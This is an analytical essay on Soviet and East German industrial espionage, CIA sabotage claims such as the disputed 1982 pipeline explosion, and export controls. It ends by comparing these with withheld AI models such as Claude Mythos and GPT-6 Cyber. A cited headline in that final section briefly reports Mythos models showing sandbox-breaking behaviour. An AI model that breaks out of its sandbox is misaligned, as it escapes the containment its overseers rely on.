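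In 1974 the Soviets imported IBM's Information Management System, a program for running large databases, but according to the CIA it never worked well. IBM's manuals were incomplete because the company expected to send its own staff to help customers. The Soviets had turned down that help, perhaps for good security reasons.

### How far the gap in microelectronics closed

The white paper puts the West's overall lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and four to six years in 1985. It attributes most of the improvement to Western manufacturing equipment, much of it illegally acquired. If these estimates are right, Soviet industry covered about 16 years of Western progress in ten years, a remarkable pace for an industry that Weiss and Roald Sagdeev both thought was far behind.

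Other estimates put the Soviets further behind. In 1984, American intelligence analysts estimated that the West led by two to ten years in microelectronic production, though they considered the two sides roughly equal in military applications. They put the Soviet lag in computers at three to ten years and expected it to grow during the rest of the decade. Weiss put the lag in both fields at more than ten years, and Sagdeev put it at 15.

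Some of this disagreement probably comes from measuring different things. A country can make a modern chip in a laboratory or a favoured military plant years before it can make the same chip cheaply in large numbers. The 1984 analysts reported that the main Soviet military producers often had yields of 5 to 10 percent, so at least nine out of ten chips were faulty. A factory with a 10 percent yield must process five times as much silicon as one with a 50 percent yield to deliver the same number of working chips. This helps explain the Soviet demand for silicon, and why the Electronics Ministry was prepared to spend 4.5 million rubles on chip testers.

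Low yields matter less to a missile programme, which may need only a few thousand good chips and can pay whatever they cost, but they cripple a computer industry that wants to put machines in every factory and office. So the gap could have been small in weapons and very large in the economy as a whole.

The white paper also says that the Soviets might soon gain less from copying chips. To copy the denser chips that American and Japanese firms were starting to make, an engineer would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together, and master more complex processing. Each copy would need better Western equipment and much more time. The paper predicts that this would widen the gap with the West again, but warns that Soviet military capabilities would keep improving if the collectors obtained the next generation of materials, equipment and parts.

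### The supercomputer

According to Weiss, Soviet leaders saw a supercomputer as a "strategic attribute" that a superpower had to have. Line X never obtained the design for one, and Weiss says Soviet scientists could not build one on their own. In 1984 American intelligence analysts knew of no Soviet machine in the class of the Cray-1, Control Data's Cyber 205, or even the Illiac IV, an older American supercomputer that its operators had already shut down. Soviet engineers were developing their own series, called Elbrus. The analysts expected the second model in the mid-1980s, but the first seemed to have reliability and production problems.

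A stolen design would probably have helped less than Weiss implies. A supercomputer needs many fast, reliable components working together, and Soviet factories struggled to make such components in quantity. An engineer with a full set of Cray drawings would have faced much the same problem as the Moscow pump designers, who had the American product but couldn't get the metal.

The 1984 analysts did not think the lag in computers had seriously delayed Soviet weapons up to that point, and they expected engineers on high-priority systems to be able to design around part of the problem. Other CIA analysts believed a supercomputer would greatly improve Soviet weapons design, but the Soviet Union had built its missiles and nuclear weapons without one.

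### East Germany's espionage files

Nobody has published a statistical study of what espionage did for Soviet productivity, but there is one for East Germany, whose intelligence service supplied a good deal of Directorate T's material. The service's database of information from its sources abroad survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses it to test whether industries that received more stolen information caught up faster with their West German counterparts.

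They had 189,725 items from 1970 to 1989, each with a date, a source and a list of keywords, and used the keywords to match items to industries. They then estimated each industry's total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital, in both halves of Germany. Their main equation, in simplified form, was:

$$\Delta \log\left(\frac{\text{West German productivity}}{\text{East German productivity}}\right) = \beta \times \text{past inflow of information} + \text{controls}$$

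If β is negative, the gap later fell more, or rose less, in industries that received more information. The controls included research spending and patents or similar measures of research activity on both sides, and how far behind each East German industry was at the start.

β was negative. An increase of one standard deviation in the inflow of information reduced the productivity gap by 6.9 percentage points. The figure in the published version is 7.3, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022), a summary by an American technology policy institute.

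A simple correlation could mislead, for example if the Stasi sent its informants after industries that were about to improve anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only information from informants who were already in place at the start of the period. They also repeated it using the sudden loss of particular informants, which cut off an industry's supply of information for reasons unrelated to its prospects. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects. As expected, they found no apparent effect of East German espionage on the gap between West Germany and other rich countries.

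The overall benefit was modest, and estimates of its size differ between versions of one study, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*. The average productivity gap between West and East Germany was 189 percent in 1989. The 2017 version estimates that the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage, and another version gives 9.5 percent. The final article (Glitz and Meyersson 2020) estimates that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower.

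These are different measures, but the estimates still disagree after conversion. If a gap of 189 percent means that West German industry was 2.89 times as productive, then another 6.3 points would lower the East-to-West ratio by only about 2 percent. The estimated effect of a given amount of information barely changed between 2017 and publication, so the estimates probably differ because the economists changed how they added up the effects over 20 years. Even the largest estimate is small compared with the gap.

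Espionage made far more difference in electronics. The productivity gap between West and East Germany in that sector was 416 percent in 1989, and the 2017 paper estimates that it would have been 562 percent without stolen information. Even after two decades of intensive spying, East German electronics was only about a fifth as productive as West Germany's.

Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality items. Soviet evaluators similarly judged that only 5 to 10 percent of satisfied requirements were among the most significant for military research. The benefit was also greatest in industries that were already close to the West German level. The F-18 radar fits this pattern, because the engineers who received the documents already knew how to build fighter radars. Electronics fits it less well, and the gain there may have come from the large volume of information.

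### What espionage did to East German research

Glitz and Meyersson also found that espionage tended to crowd out East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information invested less in open research and development. If East Germany would have done more of its own research without the stolen information, a calculation that ignores this would overstate the benefit of espionage.

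The historian Kristie Macrakis gives this drawback much more weight. She had spent more than a decade studying Stasi databases, according to Georgia Tech's *Cold War Espionage Paid Off—Until it Backfired* (2017). Glitz and Meyersson summarise her 2008 book, in which she concludes that the Stasi's scientific and technical espionage was ultimately a failure. She argues that secrecy conflicted with the openness that science needs, and that East Germany became less able to innovate as it put more resources into stealing.

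OODA Loop, a security news site, reproduces some of her comments from a *Science* article on the economists' study. She credits espionage with early successes, including a "reinvention" of polyurethane and a copy of the IBM 360, but says the whole computing effort was "a fiasco" in the end. Problems began in the late 1970s and 1980s, when East Germany wanted to make a one-megabit memory chip (the article says "1-megabyte"). That took far more spying and smuggling than earlier projects, and she thinks easy access to secrets had by then weakened investment in research.

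Meyersson told the same magazine that espionage could help a country keep up but could not make it a world leader. This is close to Macrakis's view, although the 2017 paper calls the East German programme a success. The difference is partly that Glitz and Meyersson measured an average across industries against what would have happened without spying, while Macrakis asked whether East Germany got a working computer industry for its money. Both accounts are consistent with an electronics sector that espionage helped considerably but that was still five times less productive than its rival.

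*Out of Sight* (2008), an article by another historian, uses the career of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of East Germany's most capable spies, to question the Stasi's reputation for success and the economic importance of its work. A single career is weaker evidence than the full database, but a database can't show whether a factory managed to use a particular smuggled machine.

Some of these findings probably carry over to the Soviet Union. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) cautions against applying the study to present-day China, because the United States deliberately cut East Germany off from new technology and East Germany had a more centralised economy. Both conditions also broadly held in the Soviet Union. But the Soviet economy was much larger and more self-sufficient, and its military industries took far more of the stolen material, so the East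 German percentages are a poor guide to how much the Soviets gained.

### Whether complex weapons can be copied

The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli offer a general explanation for results like these. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that advanced weapons have become steadily harder to imitate since the late nineteenth century because they have become so much more complex. They contrast Imperial Germany, which built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, with China, which has struggled to match American stealth fighters despite modern communications and cyber espionage. In The Washington Post, they add that a country needs an advanced industrial, scientific and technological base before it can use stolen designs.

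Gilli and Gilli's claim that imitation no longer saves time or money seems to contradict the five years that Soviet engineers gained from the F-18 papers, but it concerns whether a country can reproduce the performance of a whole weapon. The Soviets usually wanted a component or a design method for a weapon of their own, and they had a huge arms industry that could use it. China's difficulties with a complete stealth fighter don't show that a stolen radar algorithm is worthless. The Gillis' argument applies better to Soviet microchips, because the factory limited how good a copy could be.

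The Gillis have had several critics. The political scientist Robert Farley pointed out that China is behind the United States in stealth technology but ahead of other countries. The Gillis acknowledge his point in their reply, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019). The objection is reasonable, since a country that reaches second place by imitation has gained something even if it never overtakes the leader. Soviet military planners could have made the same argument about their radars. *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) continued the debate in *International Security*, which had published the original article.

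### Whether copying kept Soviet computers behind

Even a good Soviet copy of an IBM computer would match a design that was already years old, because engineers could not start copying until IBM had built the machine. They then had to obtain it or its documentation, understand it, and get a Soviet version into production. IBM announced the 360 in 1964, and Ryad development began in 1969. When the radio ministry asked for documentation on the 370 in the mid-1970s, that series was also several years old.

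Relying on Western technology may also have left Soviet engineers with less design experience. The CIA argued in 1984 that engineers who studied an imported machine might see exactly what its designers had done and still be "ill prepared to carry the embodied technology further", because they had not designed it themselves. The agency cited at least three Western studies of the Soviet chemical industry, in which decades of heavy imports had tended to perpetuate dependence. In computing, the Soviets had bought 1,300 Western systems since 1972, even though the Ryad programme was supposed to supply them with modern machines. The white paper makes a related point about weapons, that the Soviets had to follow the technical direction the West chose.

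The first objection to this argument is that Soviet industry was slow to use its own ideas as well as other people's. The CIA paper cites a comparison in which 66 percent of new American inventions and 64 percent of West German ones were in use after two years, against 23 percent of Soviet ones. An institute that designed an original computer in 1969 would have relied on the same factories and managers and had the same shortage of good components. It would also have needed to write all the software, which the Ryad designers could hope to take from IBM.

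Copying doesn't always leave engineers dependent. Soviet designers copied the American B-29 bomber and the Rolls-Royce Nene jet engine in the 1940s, then went on to design their own bombers and engines. In computing, American analysts saw signs in 1984 that the Soviets could do original design work on everything from microcomputers to mainframes despite years of copying, and the Elbrus machines were one result of such work.

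The strongest evidence against the argument that copying preserved the Soviet lag is in microelectronics, where the lag fell from 10–12 years to 4–6, if the Pentagon's figures are right. Copying could still stop the lag from falling much further, though. A country that is 12 years behind and needs five years to copy and produce a chip can catch up by seven years, but it then stays five years behind unless it learns to copy faster or to design its own chips. By 1985 the Soviets may have been close to that limit, and denser chips were about to make copying slower.

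This claim is weaker than saying that copying ruined Soviet computing, which would require knowing what the designers would have achieved if their government had not followed IBM. The East German case doesn't answer that question either, because East Germany also copied the IBM 360. Copying did harm East Germany by crowding out its own research, but the electronics figures suggest that a country could suffer this harm and still be better off than without the stolen designs.

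## How the West used its knowledge of Soviet requirements

Between 1982 and 1985, the United States and its allies used their knowledge of what the Soviet Union wanted and who was collecting it to expel collectors, supply doctored goods, and restrict access to technology the Soviets still wanted. These methods interfere with each other, because collectors must still be in place to receive doctored goods, and an expulsion warns the Soviets that someone has leaked information.

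The list was also going out of date. Vetrov stopped supplying papers in February 1982, and the VPK probably revised its requirements every year. If collectors filled about a third of the open requirements annually, 30 percent of the 1981 list, or about 1,000 requirements, would still have been open after three years. Ministries also amended and dropped requests, so the real number was probably lower. The list would have been most useful until about 1984.

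### Expulsions

On 5 April 1983 France expelled 47 Soviet officials, accusing them all of seeking military and high-technology secrets. They included the third-ranking diplomat at the embassy, who reportedly headed KGB operations in France, and the director of a cultural exchange programme. The Soviet news agency Tass called the decision "absolutely arbitrary". The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets blast French expulsion of officials* reported that diplomats in Moscow expected the Soviets to expel some French officials in return.

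The French veterans' association AASSDN attributes the expulsions to the Farewell affair, but French newspapers and magazines gave other reasons at the time and later. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *French patience snapped by Soviet snooping on high-tech industries and military bases*, French counter-intelligence had known the names of the diplomats involved for at least three years, since before Vetrov's first delivery. Jean Rochet, a former head of counter-intelligence, had accused the French Foreign Ministry of ignoring what Soviet diplomats were doing. The magazine *Le Point*, in an article filed with the CIA's *Letter to Harold P. Lux from (Sanitized)* (1983), described the expulsions as Mitterrand's break with his predecessors' caution and said that he had followed industrial espionage closely. Two years later it said that a secret ministry report had prompted them. According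 to a summary of this second account in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985), French officials discovered in January 1983 that the Soviets had been bugging six teleprinters at the French embassy in Moscow since late 1976.

These explanations are compatible. French officers could have identified most of the 47 by watching them, learned from Vetrov's papers what they had been sent to collect, and taken the bugged teleprinters as a reason to act that spring. But if the officers already had the names, Vetrov's main contribution to the French expulsions was to convince a president that the problem was serious.

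The 1985 white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense counts 141 Soviets expelled from 25 countries in 1983, many of them attached in some way to the Ministry of Foreign Trade. France expelled a third of them, and the other 24 countries expelled about four each. Some of the expulsions had nothing to do with technology. Ireland, for example, expelled Soviets that September because Soviet officials had bugged foreign embassies. Others were closer to Line X's work. Japan expelled Soviets in June because Soviet officials had set up a local front company to re-export embargoed Western technology. The United States quietly sent three Soviets home in April after catching them trying to obtain secret technology, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

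The 141 is hard to match to the larger totals in accounts of Farewell. Weiss writes that about 200 Soviet intelligence officers "and their sources" were expelled or compromised after the CIA's deputy director toured Europe to brief NATO governments. Oleson gives 47 officers from France, another 150 from other countries over the following year, and 200 more whom the KGB withdrew before anyone could arrest or expel them. His first two numbers add up to 197, so he and Weiss may be repeating the same estimate, although Weiss includes agents and Oleson counts only officers. With the withdrawals, Oleson's total is almost 400, well above the nearly 300 Line X officers whom the white paper puts abroad and the 200 to 250 whom Vetrov named. Some of these people must have been GRU officers or other KGB staff, or the accounts counted some people twice.

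Even without Vetrov's help, Western governments expelled Soviet officials for this kind of work. In April 1981, before the French had shared his material with anyone, Norway expelled three members of the Soviet trade mission in Oslo, reportedly for industrial espionage. *Expulsion of Soviet Representatives from Foreign Countries 1970-81* lists this case and others from that year.

### Doctored goods

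In January 1982 Weiss took a plan to William Casey, the director of the CIA. By Oleson's account, Casey's staff had spent months looking for a response to Line X, and the usual proposal was to expel its officers once their agents were known. Weiss suggested instead that American intelligence supply its own versions of the products Line X wanted, which would look genuine on arrival in the Soviet Union and fail later.

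Weiss thought the plan was one of the rare intelligence operations that could work even if the Soviets found out. He reasoned that if a double agent told the KGB that the Americans were tampering with its purchases, the Soviets, "being a suspicious lot", would probably question and reject everything Line X had collected, including the genuine items.

The argument depends on how easily the Soviets could tell good items from bad ones. An engineer who doubts a stolen formula can settle the question by testing it in a laboratory. Chips and software suit the plan much better because a fault can stay inactive during acceptance tests, and finding one good unit doesn't show that the next is good. The Soviets also used copied items for years, so doubts about one purchase could spread to equipment already in service. Even so, it seems unlikely that they would have rejected everything. The F-18 radar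 papers had been useful before the operation began, and ministries that had seen such savings would have had a strong reason to keep asking for more.

According to Weiss, the CIA's project leader and his associates studied the Farewell papers, export licence applications and other intelligence to find openings, and American companies helped prepare the products. The FBI handled the domestic side of the operation, and the CIA handled the overseas side. Casey told only a few people. Oleson, drawing on a *Wired* article by Alex French and a CIA course paper, writes that Casey briefed the secretaries of state, defense and commerce and the director of the FBI. He adds that Casey kept the operation from Congress, the White House chief of staff James Baker, and sceptical CIA officials.

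Weiss claims that altered chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. He also says the Pentagon passed on misleading information about stealth aircraft, tactical aircraft and space defence. Oleson cites the historian Derek Leebaert's account of how the president of Texas Instruments let the Soviets intercept one of the company's chip testers in Rotterdam, which had been altered to work normally only for the first few months. A tester would have been a clever choice, because a faulty one makes a factory's checks on all its chips unreliable, and Soviet industry was short of good testers.

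No public document confirms any of this. Apart from his own memory, Weiss's main source for the programme's existence was a report in the trade magazine *Aviation Week and Space Technology*. His only source for the claim that the Soviet space shuttle was a rejected NASA design was a conversation with the NASA administrator James Fletcher, which can't support it. The Soviet leadership approved its shuttle programme in 1976, six years before Weiss's meeting with Casey, so the deception operation could at most have supplied misleading details. Oleson also lists the shuttle among the successes and wrongly says that it never flew. It made one uncrewed orbital flight in November 1988.

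Weiss's statement that the Soviets never detected the programme is also doubtful. He wrote it in 1996, five years before the FBI discovered that its agent Robert Hanssen had been spying for Moscow. Oleson, citing the CIA course paper, says Hanssen was in the room when Weiss briefed the FBI director on the operation. He also reports, from a video documentary, that the CIA officer Aldrich Ames told the KGB that the Americans might be feeding it false shuttle data. If either man passed this on, the Soviets learned of the operation by some point after 1985. William Safire, a *New York Times* columnist and former colleague of Weiss, claimed that suspicion of stolen software held up the work of thousands of Soviet technicians and scientists. That would require the Soviets to have detected the tampering, so Safire's claim and Weiss's can't both be true of the same period.

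In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, KGB veteran Mikhail Leontyev said the KGB thoroughly checked its secret purchases. Those checks would not have caught chips designed to pass inspection, and Leontyev had his service's reputation to defend, but the only Soviet testimony contradicting him is second-hand.

The operation probably existed, since Weiss published his account in the CIA's journal while many of those involved were still alive. How much damage it did is unknown.

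### The Siberian pipeline explosion

The best-known story about the operation is that it blew up a gas pipeline. The story comes from *At the Abyss*, the March 2004 memoir of Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force who worked on the National Security Council staff in 1982. Press reports repeated it before the book came out, including The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*.

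In Reed's version, the Soviets needed software to control the valves, compressors and storage facilities on their new pipeline from Siberia, and the United States refused to sell it. The KGB sent an officer to steal it from a Canadian supplier. The CIA, warned by Vetrov's papers, altered the software with the Canadians' help before the officer took it. The program ran normally for some months, then reset the pumps and valves to produce more pressure than the welds could stand. Reed called the result "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space". He recalled that the air force's intelligence chief put it at three kilotons, and that the American military command watching for attacks feared a missile launch. Satellites designed to detect nuclear explosions picked up no electromagnetic pulse.

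Reed may well have remembered a real alarm at the White House, but he had no first-hand knowledge of its cause. He writes that Weiss came down the hall and told the staff not to worry, then took "another twenty years" to explain why. The passage is in Safire's February 2004 column, as reposted by a forum user called Igal. Reed's evidence that the CIA caused the explosion is therefore what Weiss told him in about 2002. Weiss's 1996 article mentions flawed turbines on a pipeline, but not sabotaged software or an explosion. Weiss died in late 2003, before Reed's book appeared, so journalists could not ask him about the difference.

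The dates don't fit well either. Accounts put the explosion in April, in June, in the summer or around Halloween of 1982. Reed said the software was set to run for four or five months before it failed. Weiss proposed the plan in January, and Oleson writes that shipments began within a few months. Even if the CIA had altered the software and the Soviets had installed it within days of Weiss's proposal, it could not have failed before May. If altering and installing it took a few months, only the Halloween date is realistic. The export pipeline to Western Europe was also still under construction in 1982, so an explosion that year could not have caused the billions of dollars in lost gas sales that Oleson describes.

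Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region in 1982, called Reed's account "rubbish". He told The Moscow Times that a gas pipeline had exploded that April about 50 kilometres from Tobolsk, and that a government commission had blamed the builders for failing to put in a bend to allow for changes in temperature or to weight the pipe down in marshy ground. On a warm day the pipe rose out of the swamp and expanded, and when it cooled that night it snapped and gave off a spark. The flames reached a second pipeline 12 metres away. Nobody was hurt, and Chelyabinsk went without gas for a day. He said the damaged lines were not part of the export pipeline, and that he knew of no other gas explosion in the region that year.

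Pchelintsev had reasons to deny that the CIA had fooled the KGB, and the Soviet Union had kept the accident secret until Reed's book came out. But he named a place, a month and a city that lost its gas, all of which someone could check. Reed's book was vaguer, placing the explosion in the Siberian wilderness in the summer. Pchelintsev's April date is too early for the software plot, so if this was the fire that American satellites saw, the CIA did not cause it.

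Oleson quotes another explanation from a journalist, whose anonymous source said that an engineer had kept raising the pressure in a leaking pipeline until a passing train set off the gas. This account can probably be dismissed because it closely resembles a disaster near Ufa in June 1989, when two trains ignited gas from a leaking pipeline and hundreds of people died.

Thomas Rid, a political scientist who studies cyber conflict, found no media reports from 1982 that confirmed the explosion, although the media did report other Soviet pipeline accidents in those years. He concluded that the evidence was too thin to prove a successful logic bomb, meaning malicious code that waits for a set moment to act. According to a review of his book in Inside Story, he also argued that declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage don't mention the incident, and that technical experts doubted anyone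 could have hidden such code in the simple software of 1982. The review wrongly calls Pchelintsev the former head of the KGB, which makes his denial sound more authoritative than it was.

No American document has turned up either. Researchers at the National Security Archive, a private institute in Washington that obtains and publishes declassified records, retold Reed's story as fact in *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), but admitted that they had found no primary sources or government documents about the explosion, though they had filed requests for them. According to the blog dirtymoneycrime, in *The CIA Says it Blew up a Russian Gas Pipeline in 1982*, Reed said that the CIA had approved his book. Such a review normally looks for secrets rather than errors, so approval is weak support for his story. The security writer Bruce Schneier recommended the *Wired* article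 on Weiss in *Story of Gus Weiss* (2020), but doubted whether the campaign had caused an explosion and whether there had been one at all.

There probably was a pipeline fire in Siberia in 1982, but there is no good evidence that the CIA caused it. If the CIA did put altered turbines or software on a Soviet pipeline, the result may have been only breakdowns, which is all Weiss claimed in print.

### Tighter controls

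The CIA set up a Technology Transfer Intelligence Center soon after it received the Farewell papers, and the Pentagon formed groups to assess the damage and look for ways to tighten controls. Weiss says the papers also influenced Reagan's general policy on the Soviet Union, National Security Decision Directive 75 of January 1983, which put more emphasis on preventing the loss of technology. US Customs had already begun Operation Exodus, a campaign against illegal exports, in late 1981.

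By 1985 the United States, Western Europe and Japan had added selected items to the COCOM list. Most of these countries had also taken some of the other steps listed by the Office of the Secretary of Defense, such as toughening law enforcement, briefing companies on security, screening visitors from the Soviet bloc, and checking government documents before publication.

The Soviet requirements helped Western governments decide what to guard first. Export control officials can see that a product is advanced, but not whether a rival could manage without it. The Soviet papers indicated that the most important weakness was in making reliable products in volume. Pentagon analysts therefore singled out automatic test equipment as the most important thing to deny the Soviets, because it could relieve the "acute Soviet qualitative deficiencies" in making weapons. An official who knew only how Western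 products performed might well have put the fastest computers first.

The white paper also forecasts what the Soviets would go after next, including machines for drawing circuit patterns with electron beams, supercomputers, equipment for making carbon composites, and computer controls for metalworking machines. The Soviets already had such controls.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four very large milling machines for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that controlled them. The machines could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once, far beyond what COCOM allowed, so the exporters described them to their governments as a simpler type that could be sold freely. The machines arrived at a Leningrad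 shipyard in 1982 and 1983. More accurately shaped propellers make submarines quieter and therefore harder to find.

The sale is a good test of whether tighter controls stopped diversion, because it took place while the controls were being tightened. The companies signed the contract before Mitterrand told Reagan about Vetrov, but they delivered the machines after the CIA had set up its new centre, in roughly the same months as the expulsions. The Americans had information about what the Soviets wanted. The white paper mentions several Soviet acquisitions for making submarines quieter, and the GRU had obtained an acoustic analyser for this purpose. By September 1985, when the white paper named computer controls for metalworking as a likely target, the propeller machines had been in Leningrad for two years.

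Knowing the Soviet requirement didn't help because licensing failed. Japanese and Norwegian officials accepted false descriptions of the goods, and nobody inspected the machines. Hitori Kumagai, an employee of the Japanese trading company that had arranged the deal, reported it to COCOM in December 1985 after falling out with his employer. Toshiba Machine denied everything when Japanese officials asked, and the scandal became public only in 1987. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and the US Congress imposed trade sanctions on the companies in 1988.

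The value of the machines to the Soviet navy is disputed. American officials blamed them for a costly loss of advantage in submarine warfare. But Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, and the navy had other help, including American secrets sold by the naval warrant officer John Walker.

We can't tell from one sale how common such diversions were. But this sale became public only about four years after the last of the four machines arrived, and only because of an informant, so American analysts in 1985 could easily have been unaware of diversions from 1983 and 1984.

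### Whether Soviet collection recovered

Weiss writes that Line X's operations in Europe collapsed, and then makes the stronger claim that "the heart of Soviet technology collection crumbled and would not recover". Oleson similarly says that the expulsions "effectively neutered" Line X. Neither gives figures for what the Soviets collected after 1983.

The 1985 white paper gives a very different impression. Its analysts expected the Soviets to satisfy more than 5,000 requirements in the 1981–85 plan, up from 3,500 in the previous one. They wrote that the KGB and the GRU had both increased their efforts significantly in the early 1980s, and that the Soviet appetite for Western technology would "continue to be voracious".

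But the white paper is weaker evidence against Weiss than it looks. If its statistics came from Vetrov, they can cover only the first year of the 1981–85 plan, since he was in prison from February 1982. The higher rate of success would then describe Line X at its height, two years before the expulsions, and the forecast would extend that rate to 1985. The analysts had some later information, since they knew that Paris had ceased to be one of Line X's largest posts after 1983. But they don't date their figure of nearly 300 Line X officers abroad. If that figure is as recent as their remark about Paris, Moscow had replaced most of the officers it lost.

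The Pentagon also had a motive for predicting growth, since a defeated enemy would not have justified stricter controls. That makes it more believable when its analysts concede that the work had become harder and more expensive for the Soviets than ever before, and that Soviet intelligence officers faced a more difficult environment worldwide.

They expected the Soviets to respond by using more contract diverters, relying more on the East European services, and bringing in client states such as Libya, Vietnam and North Korea. They also expected Moscow to approach Americans in third countries, use trading companies in the developing world, and try to search Western databases directly from the Soviet Union. Almost none of these methods required a Line X officer in a West European embassy, and diversion through Asia was already growing.

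Soviet collection could therefore have continued even if Line X collapsed in Europe. The allied services, which supplied about half of Directorate T's material, did not lose their officers in these expulsions, and Weiss accepts that some officers of the much larger GRU escaped. Governments also could not expel private diverters the way they expelled diplomats, and Richard Mueller was still trying to ship VAX computers east months after the French expulsions.

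Losing agents probably hurt the Soviet programme most. Directorate T could draw replacement officers from about 700 at home, though Western services would refuse visas to those they recognised. But an agent such as an engineer with access to secret designs took years to find and recruit, and Vetrov's papers gave leads to more than 100 agents. Weiss's claim is most plausible for the agents, who also supplied much of the best material.

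Some writers have claimed much more for the deceptions than Weiss did. The historian Anthony Cave Brown believed that they cost Moscow untold billions and ultimately led to the fall of the Soviet Union, according to Alex French. *Operazione Farewell*, an article on the Italian news site *Il Sussidiario*, calls the affair a classic counter-intelligence operation and not one of the causes of the Soviet collapse. Weiss himself thought that Farewell might deserve a footnote in the history of the end of the Cold War.

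Little is publicly known about Directorate T after 1985, but Soviet espionage in France continued. The Los Angeles Times' *France Ousts 4 Soviet Envoys in Navy Spy Case* reports that in 1986 the French expelled four more diplomats after arresting Bernard Sourisseau, a retired naval petty officer accused of watching the nuclear submarine base near Brest. Officials said that a KGB man based in Paris had recruited him, which could have happened before or after the earlier expulsions. This was military spying, and nothing in the report connects it to Line X.

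The system that issued the orders outlasted the officers Vetrov named. The East German files, which run to 1989, indicate that one of Directorate T's main suppliers kept working to the end. The VPK was still choosing requirements after 1990. When the KGB broke up in 1991, its foreign intelligence arm became a separate Russian service, the SVR, which kept a directorate for scientific and technical intelligence.

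## How a withheld AI model compares with withheld Cold War technology

Soviet industry wanted thousands of separate documents and machines, whereas a rival that wants an American AI model needs mainly one very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Developers produce the weights by training the model on thousands of specialised chips. Anyone who has the file, software to run it and enough computing power can then use the model.

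Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of theirs and sell access over the internet, where customers send requests and get answers back. Even a model on general sale is therefore partly withheld. Developers withhold some models more completely, by offering them only to selected users or to nobody.

### What developers held back in 2026

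Anthropic's Mythos models are the best-known withheld AI models. The first, Mythos Preview, went only to security partners, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026). Anthropic has since released each Mythos model alongside a public version called Fable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. Paying customers can use Fable, while Mythos goes to organisations in Anthropic's trusted access programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

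Version 5.2 followed in November on the same terms. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), screening software blocks Fable from high-risk security work, such as writing code that exploits a flaw, and from most biology research. A less capable Anthropic model answers those requests instead. Access to Mythos has also widened. Customers on the Enterprise plan can use it through a product that scans their code for flaws. On 30 November, Anthropic opened it to verified security teams in American government bodies, according to the company's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026).

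OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra widely, but the model refuses some cybersecurity requests. On 5 November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained further for security research. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI rated the new model's cyber abilities "Critical", the company's highest risk level, and planned to extend access within weeks to everyone it had approved for authorised offensive testing.

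By December 2026, both companies were mostly withholding particular functions of models they otherwise sold. This looks a lot like COCOM's performance limits on computers, but a computer under the limit and one over it were different machines, whereas Fable and Mythos share the same weights. Anyone who stole the public model's weights would presumably have the restricted model too, because the screening software appears to be separate from the model. Limiting who may use Mythos therefore does little to limit what a thief could gain. GPT-6 Cyber is a separate file and a more tempting one to steal. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra didn't refuse.

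### Knowing what to ask for

Soviet engineers mostly learned what to request by reading Western publications. A rival can learn about a withheld AI model the same way, with far less reading, because developers advertise their restricted models. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent of 1,829 software flaws that others had already published, compared with 81.3 percent for its Opus 5.5 model with its safeguards off. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 percent on a test of exploiting specified flaws, up from 32.1 percent for its predecessor.

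The companies produced these figures themselves, and outsiders have verified few of them. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Independent testing helps both the public and rivals judge a company's claims.

The Soviet radio ministry listed exact model numbers when it ordered IBM papers, but a request for a withheld AI model would need only its name. A body like the VPK would also have little to rank, since only a handful of models at any time are both withheld and better than those on sale.

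Publications reveal less about how a developer built a model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research institute RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that outsiders can partly infer a model's design from its test results, answers and speed. Some training techniques leave no visible trace. Other ideas are obvious once somebody has used them. Their example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, the first really capable reasoning model with published weights, DeepSeek-R1, followed only four months later, whereas open-weight models had taken over a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek may also have learned from o1-preview's answers, so the idea alone may not explain how quickly it caught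 up.

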